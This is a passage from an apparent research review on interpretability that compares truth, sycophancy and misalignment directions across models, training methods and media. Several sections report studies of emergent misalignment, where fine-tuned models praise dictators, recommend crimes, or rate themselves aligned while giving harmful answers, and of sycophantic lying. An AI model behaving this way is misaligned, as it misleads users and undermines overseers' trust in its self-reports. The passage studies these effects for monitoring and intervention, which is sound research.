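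Representations also shift while a model works on a problem alone. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) studied QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. They gave it block-stacking puzzles in which unrelated words replace the names of the actions, so that "pick up" might become "attack". QwQ solved 96% of the puzzles with ordinary names and about a third with the original set of substitutes.

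The researchers used 15 sets of substitute names. At regular intervals in the reasoning, they averaged the activations at each action's name and subtracted the average over all actions. As the reasoning went on, the vectors for the same action under different names became more similar, levelling off after about 7,000 tokens. The vector for "attack" came to reflect the word's meaning in the puzzle.

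Steering experiments suggested that this change helps the model. Kharlapenko and colleagues took vectors from late in successful attempts and mixed them into the model's early reasoning on other puzzles. This raised accuracy, and vectors averaged over all the sets of names raised it most. In the early layers, even random vectors helped, perhaps because they disrupted the words' usual meanings. From layer 20 on, the vectors from successful attempts worked better than random ones.

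When QwQ's base model, which had not been trained to reason at length, was given the same reasoning, its representations drifted in nearly the same way, only slightly more slowly. Although the experiment did not involve truth or a frozen probe, it shows, as the replayed conversations do, that a text can change a model's representations even if the model didn't write it. A direction extracted for "attack" from ordinary prose would give a wrong reading of the word late in such a puzzle, even though the model had interpreted the word correctly.

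### From base model to chatbot

Training can change a direction more permanently than a conversation can. A base model has learned only to continue text, and post-training turns it into a chatbot that follows instructions. The chatbot starts from the base model's weights, so researchers can compare directions in the two models coordinate by coordinate. Such a comparison would make little sense for two models trained separately from scratch.

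For simple facts, the truth direction seems to change little during post-training. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, computed difference-of-means directions in the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and found a high cosine similarity between them. On six sets of statements, a probe from the base model classified the chat model's activations with an accuracy less than four percentage points from that of the chat model's own probe. When used for steering, the base model's direction moved the chat model's answers 66% to 90% of the way to a fully confident opposite answer, compared with 62% to 88% for the chat model's own direction. The refusal direction, however, changed considerably between the two models.

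Du and colleagues took the activations from the end of a prompt that asks for "TRUE" or "FALSE". Their direction may therefore partly represent the word the model is about to produce, which may explain some of the direction's stability.

Ying and colleagues found a larger change when they tested lies told to please the user. They trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truths and applied them to their sycophancy dataset. The probes had an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both the 70-billion and the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but only 0.62 in the chat version of the larger model and 0.59 in that of the smaller one. In the chat versions, probes trained on sycophancy also transferred less well to the other truths, and the probe directions were less similar to each other. A third, smaller Llama showed the same pattern.

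Transfer could drop because post-training changed the direction for facts or because it changed how the model represents sycophantic replies. The second may be the main cause, since Du and colleagues found a stable direction for facts in the same 8-billion-parameter model. Ying and colleagues suggest that the separation could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. They did not test this by intervening on the model, and an AUROC of 0.74 is weak to begin with.

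The result also depends on how Ying and colleagues trained their probes. In two Qwen models, the gap between base and chat versions appeared only when they used a much stronger penalty on large weights than in their main experiments. A stronger penalty moves a logistic regression direction towards the difference-of-means direction, so the extraction method may account for part of the difference between model families.

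The kind of training matters as well. Besides prompting, Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B in three ways. They fine-tuned it on 300 questions answered in character. They also used a more thorough form of character training, in which the model learns from a written description of the character's outlook and then from reflections written as the character. Finally, they produced emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave much more broadly. They measured how far false statements moved on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. They also put false claims in the model's mouth, and tested whether it defended them when challenged and whether it relied on them in later reasoning:

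| Training | Movement towards true | Claims defended | Claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows concern beliefs from the character's era. For emergent misalignment, movement was measured on statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities, while the other two columns cover a wider range of claims. Character training and emergent misalignment had similar effects on behaviour, but the probe scores moved more than twice as far under emergent misalignment. How firmly a model defends a claim therefore does not reliably indicate how far the claim has moved along the truth direction.

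Emergent misalignment also rotated the truth direction. Probes trained before and after it had a cosine similarity of about 0.58, whereas probes trained after in-character fine-tuning stayed close to the original. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore trained new probes for each altered model. They also scored the misaligned models with the original probe and found movements at least as large as with the new probes, so the new probes had not created the effect.

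## What has comparing directions shown about concepts other than truth?

Most comparisons of truth directions involve a single model in different settings. Research on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow harmful training, compares directions from different models. For instance, a model trained on insecure code may praise dictators or recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. If the same direction underlies the misbehaviour of models trained on different harmful datasets, one monitor or intervention might work for all of them.

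Researchers can't directly compare vectors from two separately trained models, because their coordinates may not correspond. Suppose two models do the same computation, but the first coordinate in one model is the second in the other. The direction (1, 0) in the first model then plays the same role as (0, 1) in the second, but the cosine between them is 0.

Researchers usually avoid this problem by fine-tuning copies of one model. Many use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small update, called an adapter, that is added to them. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) points out that adapters preserve the coordinates of the original model's residual stream. Researchers can therefore compare two fine-tuned copies directly, layer by layer.

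### One direction for several misaligned models

*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA fine-tunes of one released model, each trained on a different harmful dataset, and extracted a difference-of-means direction from each. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), the cosine between any two of these directions was above 0.8 in all but four layers. The activations have 5,120 dimensions, so cosines this high can't be due to chance.

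Accounts of the extraction differ slightly. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, describe a difference of means over a misaligned model's activations, while Nadaf describes a contrast between the misaligned model and the same model before fine-tuning. The second contrast would include everything else that fine-tuning changed, such as the tone or length of the answers. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) compared misaligned and aligned responses to the same 50 prompts, and even they warn that their direction may partly encode content or style. A high cosine similarity between two models' directions could therefore mean only that their misaligned answers are similar in content or style.

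Soligo and colleagues also tested the directions by removing them. To remove a direction v of length 1 from an activation h, we subtract the part of h that lies along it:

h − (h·v)v

In one model, removing the layer-24 direction at every layer cut the rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing it only at layer 24 cut the rate to 4%. Removing the same direction from models trained on other data eliminated 90% and 78% of their misalignment.

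The last result is stronger evidence than the cosine because it is about the other models' behaviour. A cosine can be high because of a shared feature that has no effect on behaviour, but removing such a feature would not make a model behave better. A high cosine also does not guarantee that the intervention will work. If the misaligned shift in a second model has a cosine of 0.8 with the removed direction, the part left after removal still has √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 of the original length, which could have been enough to sustain most of the misalignment.

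The intervention doesn't establish that the models share only one direction, and Soligo and colleagues allow that the representation may be more complex, with several dimensions. The intervention also doesn't show how the fine-tuning produces the shift.

One experiment used a rank-one adapter, which can only add multiples of one fixed vector to its layer's output. The cosine between this vector and the misalignment direction was 0.04, so only 0.16% of the vector's squared length lay along that direction. Even so, removing the direction from the adapter's update reduced the share of misaligned answers from 17% to 13%, a drop of almost a quarter.

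The rest of the effect seems to arise as later layers process what the adapter adds. The differences the two vectors produce downstream become more alike, reaching a cosine of 0.42 by layer 40. Nadaf does not take the 0.04 as proof that the model writes misalignment along one direction and reads it along another, and relies on interventions instead.

### Was the direction there before fine-tuning?

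Nadaf looked for the source of the shared direction in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the writer as careful. Because the answer was identical, the differences between the activations had to come from the description. Nadaf used these differences to extract a four-dimensional subspace (the set of all combinations of four directions) for each of medicine, finance, sports and code.

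Overlap between subspaces is scored from 0 to 1, like a squared cosine between directions. The four subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random ones. As a control, Nadaf extracted subspaces for writing style in the same way. These overlapped more, at 0.801, probably because a formal tone is similar in medicine and in code. High overlap across domains therefore doesn't mean a concept is important for misalignment. The shared parts of the persona and style subspaces had an overlap of only 0.182, so the two were mostly distinct.

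Interventions gave stronger evidence linking the persona subspace to misalignment. Removing it from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace left them at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace's main direction to the original model made up to 45.4% of answers misaligned. But removing the subspace also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the removal may have prevented the model from playing a bad character at all.

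When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, as the model generated its answers, misalignment fell by only 36%. Soligo and colleagues reduced it much more at that stage with a single direction. This could be because they extracted the direction from a model that was already misaligned, or because their most effective intervention covered every layer instead of three.

Nadaf also measured how similarly three published fine-tunes had shifted the original model's activations. The fine-tunes scored 0.90 on an index of sharing, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. The random adapters are a better baseline than the theoretical chance value of 0.014 because the analysis itself created some overlap.

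Drake and Eberstadt compared more distantly related models, a Qwen2.5 base model and the chat model trained from it. The misalignment directions in the two had a cosine of about 0.80, but only about 0.31 after whitening, which rescales the vectors to even out how much they vary in each direction. They conclude that the shared component is real but smaller than the raw cosine suggests.

They then took a direction from one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. This made 2.83% of the answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small, but a chance resemblance between two vectors would not produce it.

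The training method also affects whether a model moves towards the misalignment direction. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA, its average activations moved towards that direction, and 3.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they updated all the weights on the same data (full fine-tuning), the activations moved slightly away from it, and 0.3% of the answers were misaligned. The cosine between the movement and the direction was 0.17 for the smallest adapter and −0.10 for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning does not always keep the rate low, because with bad medical advice it still made about 22% of the answers misaligned. Much of the evidence for a shared direction comes from models trained with LoRA, which may have made them more similar.

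### When the directions stop agreeing

The datasets in most of these studies also resemble one another, because bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice all answer people's questions. Li and colleagues extracted directions from models trained on other kinds of data. They compared fine-tunes of the same starting model at matching layers and averaged the cosines over all layers:

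| Starting model | Training datasets | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences written as code | −0.12 |

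The aesthetic preferences are unpopular but harmless, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Their direction was closer to the direction for bad medical advice than the direction for that same advice rewritten as code was. Format therefore seems to affect the direction more than the harmfulness of the content does.

Noise may account for some of the low cosines. Changing the format of a dataset roughly halved the misalignment it caused, which may have left fewer bad answers to estimate a direction from. But noise would only move the cosines towards zero, so it wouldn't explain why they were consistently negative for the aesthetic preferences written as code.

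Li and colleagues also repeated the cross-model intervention. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, while removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. The two directions were almost orthogonal, so removing the insecure-code direction should have left the model's own direction nearly unchanged. The increase must have come from something else in the activations that overlaps with the insecure-code direction, and nobody could have predicted the increase from a cosine near zero.

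These results are compatible with those of Soligo and colleagues, whose directions did transfer among the models they tested, but limit the claim to certain kinds of training data. Li and colleagues argue that researchers should study emergent misalignment in relation to the data that caused it.

Haseeb and Tahir looked for shared components as well as shared directions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on medical, financial and sports advice and measured how much each of 368 attention heads contributed to the misalignment direction. The same three heads were among the top five in all three models. Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model.

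If the top five had been picked at random, the three models would almost never have had even one head in common. But all three started with the same heads doing the same jobs, so we should expect some overlap. The common starting point is also why we can call a head in one model the "same" head in another. Haseeb and Tahir caution that their results don't establish identical computations.

### Harmful behaviour and self-description

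A model fine-tuned on harmful data can give harmful answers and still describe itself as aligned. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six harmful datasets and asked each version which of two descriptions of an AI system, one aligned and one misaligned, it resembled more. The versions trained on financial, medical and sports advice chose the misaligned system 96% to 100% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, legal advice and security advice always chose the aligned one, but with ten answers sampled per question, they gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 92% and 97% of the questions, respectively.

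The researchers computed two difference-of-means directions for each model. One separates the model's harmful responses from its harmless ones, and the other separates responses in which it rates itself as misaligned from those in which it rates itself as aligned. In every model, the cosine between the two directions was close to zero at each layer they examined. They suggest that models represent harmful behaviour and self-assessment independently, which could explain why a model's self-assessment doesn't always match its behaviour.

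However, the cosine was also close to zero in the three models that did describe themselves as misaligned, so it can't explain the difference between the two groups. The tasks also call for different kinds of text, since the harmful responses answer open questions while many of the self-assessments are a label or a rating. The second direction may therefore partly represent which label or rating the model gave. This would fit the AUROC of the self-assessment probes, which was above 0.9 from layer 8 onwards and varied little between models or layers.

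Weckauff and colleagues compared directions from different models at the same layers and averaged the cosines. For harmful behaviour, the cosines were 0.65 to 0.81 among the financial, medical and sports models. The medical model's direction was also similar to those of the legal and security models, with cosines of 0.70 to 0.72, although the medical model described itself differently from those two. For self-assessment, the cosine was 0.89 between the legal and security models but only 0.13 between the financial and insecure-code models.

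As with truth, a low cosine did not prevent one model's probe from working on another. Probes for self-assessment transferred between all pairs of models, and did so better than the probes for harmful behaviour. The researchers trained the probes with logistic regression but computed the cosines from difference-of-means directions, so the probes may have followed different directions.

### The same concept in text and images

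A second line of work compares a concept's directions in two media within the same model. Zeng and colleagues measured cosines between text and image directions in three models and tested whether the vectors could steer generation. For each concept, they used 100 pairs of sentences, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and 100 pairs of images that an editing model had changed in opposite ways. They extracted difference-of-means vectors from the last token's activation for text and from the average activation over all image tokens for images.

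Zeng and colleagues could compare the text and image vectors directly, without fitting a translation between them, because the same weights generate both media and the vectors came from the same layers. But shared weights don't guarantee shared directions, because a model could use separate parts of its activation space for text and images.

In the middle layers of UniAR, one of the three models, text and images occupy separate regions. The average activation for happy images is more than ten times closer to the average for sad images than to the average for happy sentences. The text and image directions can still be similar, because subtracting one image average from the other cancels whatever is common to all images.

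To test transfer, Zeng and colleagues added a vector extracted from one medium while the model generated the other. A language model judged whether the output had shifted towards the intended concept. They divided the transferred vector's success by that of a vector extracted from the target medium. In UniAR's middle layers, text vectors had 84% of the image vectors' effect on images, and image vectors had 74% of the text vectors' effect on text. The left–right vectors almost never transferred in any of the three models.

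Some vectors also carried associations that were not in the examples. A vector for formal versus colloquial language changed the clothing in images, and one for English versus French produced mansard roofs and more feminine-looking people. A vector can therefore steer successfully across media and still represent more than the concept it is named after.

Directions with higher cosine similarity tended to transfer better, but not reliably. The rank correlation between cosine similarity and transfer was 0.38 over 63 combinations of model, concept and layer range. It was highest, at 0.76, for steering images with text vectors in UniAR.

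There were exceptions. In UniAR's middle layers, the text and image directions for size and for distance from the viewer had cosines of about zero. Yet for each concept, the text vector had more than 80% of the image vector's effect on images in some range of layers. In Emu3.5, most cosines were close to zero, but text vectors steered images slightly better on average than image vectors did. Zeng and colleagues think this is mainly because the image vectors were weak, which also makes ratios based on them less reliable. Other studies have also found that steering vectors with different directions can have similar effects.

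Transfer is also often stronger one way than the other, so a single symmetric measure of similarity, such as a cosine, can't predict the effect both ways. Averaged over the three models, text vectors for size had 112% of the image vectors' effect on images, but image vectors had only 32% of the text vectors' effect on text. *PRISM* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry between languages in models that call external tools. In a Qwen model, a vector extracted from Spanish had an effect of 87 percentage points on Portuguese, while one extracted from Portuguese had an effect of 62 points on Spanish.

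### Models without a common ancestor

When two models were trained separately, researchers first have to fit a map from one activation space to the other. The spaces may not even have the same number of dimensions, in which case the cosine between two raw vectors is undefined. Sadeghi and Becker run both models on the same neutral text and fit a matrix M and a vector b so that

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

where h_A and h_B are the activations of models A and B. Adding a steering vector v to h_A changes the right-hand side by Mv, so Mv is the corresponding steering vector in model B.

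A probe needs a different rule, because its weights turn an activation into a score. Let N be the matrix of a second map, fitted in the opposite direction, so that h_A ≈ N h_B + c. Substituting this into the probe's score gives

w_Aᵀh_A ≈ w_Aᵀ(N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw_A)ᵀh_B + constant

The corresponding probe in model B is therefore Nᵀw_A. In general, a steering vector and a probe that point the same way in model A point in different directions after the transfer.

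The neutral text has no concept labels, so the map can't simply learn where model B represents the concept. If the transferred vector works, both models must encode the concept along directions that the map connects. Sadeghi and Becker stress that this tests the direction's effect in model B, not whether the two representations are identical.

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted a linear map between the vectors that two models use to score possible next tokens. When this map was used to transfer steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to the 8-billion-parameter version, their effects mostly resembled those of the original vectors.

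*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses a stricter map, orthogonal Procrustes, which can rotate or reflect a space but can't stretch it. Between spaces of the same size, this map preserves all the angles within each model, so it can't make two concepts more alike by distorting the space. It also transfers steering vectors and probes by the same rule. The researchers fit the map on one set of concepts and steer with held-out concepts. Holding concepts out matters most for maps that can stretch the space. When there are fewer fitted concepts than dimensions, such a linear map can usually match each fitted concept's vector in the first model exactly to its counterpart in the second, even if the two models have nothing in common.

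## Does a shared direction show a shared mechanism?

Suppose that researchers extract one truth direction from statements about cities and another from number comparisons, find a cosine of 0.9 between them, and conclude that the model judges both kinds of statement by the same mechanism. They need five premises to get from the cosine to this conclusion:

1. Each vector captures truth, not something that merely goes with truth in its dataset.
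2. The similarity measure is apt, so a high value means that the vectors agree in a respect that matters to the model.
3. The model uses the direction, so its output depends on where an activation lies along it.
4. The model uses the direction alike in both settings, so the same shift has the same consequences.
5. The same computation writes to the direction in both settings.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. For example, Ying and colleagues extracted a general truth direction from many kinds of truth and lying. It detected falsehoods well, but steering with it had little effect.

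### Writing to a direction and reading from it

A model can use the same direction in two settings even if different computations write to it. For example, it might judge statements about cities by recalling facts and statements about numbers by comparing sizes. A single computation can also write to the direction in both settings while later layers use the result differently. That computation might check whether a statement ends as the model predicted. Later layers might use the result to choose between "TRUE" and "FALSE" in one prompt, and to adjust the model's confidence in the rest of a document in another.

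To test how the model computes the value, researchers have to intervene earlier than steering does, for instance by disabling an attention head and checking whether the value changes in both settings.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often draw causal conclusions from the wrong kind of evidence. They sort claims by the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is for associations, such as whether an activation predicts that the model will refuse a request. The middle rung is for the effects of interventions, such as whether changing the activation changes how often the model refuses. The top rung is for counterfactuals about a single case, such as which change to the activation would have made the model refuse a harmful request that a user tricked it into fulfilling. Evidence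 from one rung doesn't support claims on a higher one.

A cosine between two truth directions compares two associations, so even a cosine of 1 is only associational evidence. Steering provides stronger, interventional evidence, but the claims it supports are still limited. If an intervention changes how often a model refuses, Joshi and colleagues would accept that it works under the conditions tested, but not that it locates *the* refusal mechanism or will work against new kinds of attack.

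Even evidence at the right level may fit several explanations. If topic changes whenever sentiment does in a set of texts, no analysis of those texts can separate a sentiment direction from a topic direction. Likewise, no analysis of a dataset of uncontroversial statements can separate a direction for "true" from one for "commonly believed".

Some researchers prefer to judge interpretability methods by whether they work on a measurable task, without first explaining how the model works. Joshi and colleagues reply that causal assumptions help specify when success on such a task should carry over to new conditions. This matters for truth probes because people most want to use them on statements nobody can check.

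### When direction and activity come apart

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two features can share a direction but have little else in common. They study sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features. Each feature has a direction d of length 1 and a nonnegative strength h that depends on the input, and it contributes hd to the sum.

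Two features can therefore be similar in where they point or in when they are active. The cosine between d₁ and d₂ measures the first kind of similarity. The second is their co-activation,

ρ = E[h₁h₂] / √(E[h₁²] × E[h₂²])

where E stands for the average over inputs. Co-activation is 0 if the features are never active together and 1 if their strengths are always proportional.

The cosine between two features' directions and their co-activation do not constrain each other. Suppose all activations lie along one direction g, and half are 1 unit long and half are 3 units long. One feature accounts for the short activations and another for the long ones. Both features have direction g, so their cosine is 1, but they are never active on the same input, so their co-activation is 0.

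For the opposite case, let g₁ and g₂ be at right angles, and let every activation equal z(g₁ + g₂), where z varies from input to input. One feature contributes zg₁ and the other zg₂. The directions have cosine 0, but both features have strength z, so their co-activation is E[z²]/E[z²] = 1. In both cases the features reconstruct every activation exactly, so poor autoencoder training doesn't explain the mismatch between cosine and co-activation.

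To compare what two features do, Suvorikova and colleagues remove each feature's contribution and look at the changes in the model's output. Suppose that the later layers multiply every activation by the same matrix J. Removing a feature then changes the output by −hJd. The causal similarity of two features is the average inner product of their changes, divided by the typical sizes of the changes. The strengths and the directions separate, which gives

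causal similarity = ρ × cos(Jd₁, Jd₂)

This is the co-activation times the cosine between the directions after the later layers have transformed them.

In the case with one direction, the causal similarity is 0 × 1 = 0. With two directions, it depends on J. If the output is the sum of the coordinates along g₁ and g₂, both directions change it in the same way. The cosine after the map and the causal similarity are then both 1, although the original directions are at right angles.

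Almost parallel directions can have opposite effects. The vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.99/1.01 ≈ 0.98. If the later layers use only the second coordinate, the vectors reduce to 0.1 and −0.1, which have a cosine of −1.

The cosine after the map has the same form as the Mahalanobis cosine, with JᵀJ in place of the covariance matrix Σ. It gives more weight to directions that strongly affect the output, while the Mahalanobis cosine gives more weight to directions along which the data vary a lot. These directions may differ, so a measure can predict a probe's transfer almost perfectly and still be a poor guide to how the model uses the direction.

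Only part of this result applies to truth directions. A difference of means is comparable to d, because both are vectors that one can add to an activation. The weights of a logistic regression probe are more like the part of an autoencoder that calculates h, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly.

Co-activation also works poorly for comparing datasets. A feature for the truth of statements about cities would rarely be active on the same input as one for the truth of number comparisons. The formula compares effects only on inputs where both features are active, so their causal similarity would be close to 0 even if the model used both features in the same way.

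The lesson about J does carry over to real models. Their later layers are not linear, so J changes with the input, and the same vector can have different effects in two settings. Lampinen and colleagues found a vector that made "Yes" more likely in short prompts but "No" more likely after a long conversation. Whether a model uses a direction the same way in both settings depends on J, and the cosine between two directions gives no information about J.

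### A control direction that steered truth judgements

One of Marks and Tegmark's controls shows that steering can work even when it's doubtful that the vector captures truth. Their probes for telling a text's most probable ending from its hundredth most probable were poor at classifying true and false statements, and on some datasets they did worse than chance. Marks and Tegmark nevertheless used the direction from this text to steer judgements about Spanish translations, with these normalized indirect effects (NIEs):

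| Source of the direction | LLaMA-2-13B, false to true | LLaMA-2-13B, true to false | LLaMA-2-70B, false to true | LLaMA-2-70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable text, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Probable text, logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Number comparisons, difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

In the smaller model, the difference-of-means direction from probable text had more effect on false statements than the direction from number comparisons, even though the number comparisons are themselves true and false statements. Probes trained on the number comparisons also classified the translations very accurately.

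Marks and Tegmark suggest that the control may have worked because truth and probability are strongly correlated in the translations (r = 0.95). This correlation explains why the control probes classified the translations accurately despite failing elsewhere, but it is less clear that it explains the steering. The correlation holds across a set of statements, whereas steering adds a vector to the activation for one statement without changing its text. The answer changes only if later layers respond to something in that vector.

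The model might be responding to probability, if it treats plausible sentences as true. Or the vector might partly encode truth, since a model's most probable continuation is presumably correct more often than its hundredth most probable, and a difference of means picks up every such imbalance. The weak effect of logistic regression doesn't help decide between these explanations, because in the smaller model its directions steered weakly whatever data they came from. The vector's length may also matter. Marks and Tegmark added the full difference between the two class averages, so the intervention is larger when the averages are further apart.

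Marks and Tegmark ran the interventions only on plain translations. Negated translations could help distinguish the explanations, because true negated statements tend to be less probable than false ones. A model that judges these statements correctly can't be treating probable sentences as true. A vector that carried only probability should therefore lose or reverse its effect, while one that carried truth should still work. Marks and Tegmark say they could not explain why the control intervention succeeded.

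### Different directions with similar effects

A low cosine doesn't establish that two mechanisms are separate either. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, compared ways of making Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B less sycophantic. They made one vector for this purpose by taking the difference between the mean activations for sycophantic and honest answers to about 2,000 questions. They took other vectors from a published library of roles. Each of these is the difference between the model's activations when it plays a role, such as Skeptic, Judge or Devil's Advocate, and when it acts as its usual assistant. In the test, a user stated a philosophical opinion, and the model chose between two answers, one of which matched it.

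No role vector had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.17 with the sycophancy vector. Yet on average, the three role vectors lowered the log probability of the agreeing answer, relative to the other answer, by 68% as much as the sycophancy vector did in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen.

The small overlap between the role vectors and the sycophancy vector can't explain why adding a role vector made Gemma less sycophantic. The sycophancy vector points towards more sycophancy, and its cosines with the three role vectors were zero or slightly positive. If only the overlap mattered, adding a role vector would have left sycophancy unchanged or slightly increased it. The reduction must have come from the rest of the role vector, at least if the effects of its parts add up.

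The figure for Qwen is weaker evidence, because random vectors of the same length also reduced sycophancy in that model, on average by about 40% as much as the role vectors did. The role vectors' effect was only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations larger than the random average, compared with 2.5 to 3.8 in Gemma. Kelkar and colleagues also caution that near-orthogonal vectors may still act through the same mechanism later in the model. Suvorikova and colleagues' formula allows for this, since J can map two orthogonal directions to the same output.

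*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* reports cases where the cosine similarity between steering vectors did not match their effect. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong answer, such as the opinion of a Stanford professor, and tried to steer the models to mention the cue in their written reasoning. In Gemma-3 12B, a vector from one question set, BBH, also worked on another, MMLU, although the cosine between the two sets' vectors was only 0.04. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from three question sets had cosines of 0.33 to 0.46 with one another, but steering had almost no effect on two of the sets.

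The cosine of 0.04 between the BBH and MMLU vectors is hard to interpret because the BBH vector came from layer 3 and the MMLU vector from layer 10, and a concept's direction can change with depth. The researchers also extracted vectors for different cues at one middle layer per model. The average cosine between these vectors was 0.88 in both Gemma-3 4B and Gemma-3 12B, yet steering worked reliably only in the 12B model. However, the steering tests used other layers, so this comparison is also imperfect.

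How well a vector worked in a new setting depended mostly on that setting. Its effect there correlated strongly with the effect of the new setting's own vector (0.87 across cues and 0.97 across question sets), but only weakly with its effect in its original setting (0.11 and 0.22). Shared measurement noise inflates the two high correlations, but the pattern remained in a check for that noise. Some settings may respond to many different vectors, in which case successful transfer would be weak evidence that two vectors have anything in common. Comparing the transferred vectors with random ones would test this.

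*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a general reason why steering can't single out one direction. Adding a small vector v to the activations changes the output by approximately Jv, where J is the Jacobian of the output with respect to those activations. If another small vector w satisfies Jw = 0, then J(v + w) = Jv, so v and v + w have approximately the same effect. For example, if the output depends only on the first coordinate, (1, 2) and (1, −2) have the same effect even though their cosine similarity is −0.6.

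In a real model, J varies between inputs, and w would have to leave the output unchanged on all of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath therefore also ran experiments, steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct towards truthfulness once with a difference of means and once with a principal component. The cosine between the two vectors was 0.08 in Llama and −0.32 in Qwen, but automatic ratings of the outputs differed by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. This result means little unless both vectors changed the outputs, since two vectors that do almost nothing would also produce outputs with similar ratings.

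Orthogonality doesn't guarantee independence either, as a 2025 study of refusal found orthogonal directions that affected each other.

### How a small model comes to encode truth

Researchers have to know what a computation is before they can tell whether two settings share it. Ravfogel and colleagues worked out the computation in a one-layer transformer trained on sequences of two subjects and their attributes.

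Their account begins with why a model would track truth. True statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues checked this in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event really happened. Of the events the annotators were certain about, 2.1% had not happened, and two events from the same article were both in this group about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that detects one false statement can therefore predict the next statement better by relying less on its memorized facts.

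The trained weights reveal how the small model does this. At the end of a statement, attention combines a contribution from the subject with one from the attribute. In a simplified version, each word stands for its own vector of length 1, and all these vectors are at right angles. The subject "France" contributes Paris − France, which is the attribute the model has memorized minus the subject itself. The attribute "Paris" contributes the opposite. For a true statement, the two cancel:

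(Paris − France) + (France − Paris) = 0

If the statement pairs France with Rome, the sum is

(Paris − France) + (Italy − Rome)

which has a length of 2.

Before the model normalizes the activation, no single direction separates true from false statements, because every false pair leaves a different remainder. Normalization creates the separation by rescaling the activation to a fixed length. Suppose that every activation also contains the same vector p, of length 1. For a true statement, the activation is just p, so rescaling it to length 1 leaves it unchanged. For a false statement, the activation also contains a remainder of length 2, perpendicular to p. Its total length is √(1² + 2²) = √5, so rescaling shrinks the part along p to 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. A probe along p can then distinguish true statements from false ones.

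Normalization also makes the model predict the next attribute more confidently after a true statement than after a false one. It shrinks the signal that predicts the attribute less when the statement is true, so the signal stays stronger.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that true and false statements are not linearly separable in the simplified model without normalization. In a version where they trained all the parameters, probes also did no better than guessing before normalization but succeeded after it. This version memorized the facts within about 1,000 training batches, and the truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500.

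The way models with more layers computed truth varied across training runs. In some runs, the model encoded the truth of the first statement at that statement's last token and then copied it to the next token. In others, the next token attended directly to the first statement's subject and attribute. Either way, a probe at the next token could detect whether the first statement was true. So the same readout can come from different computations, even in models trained on the same kind of data.

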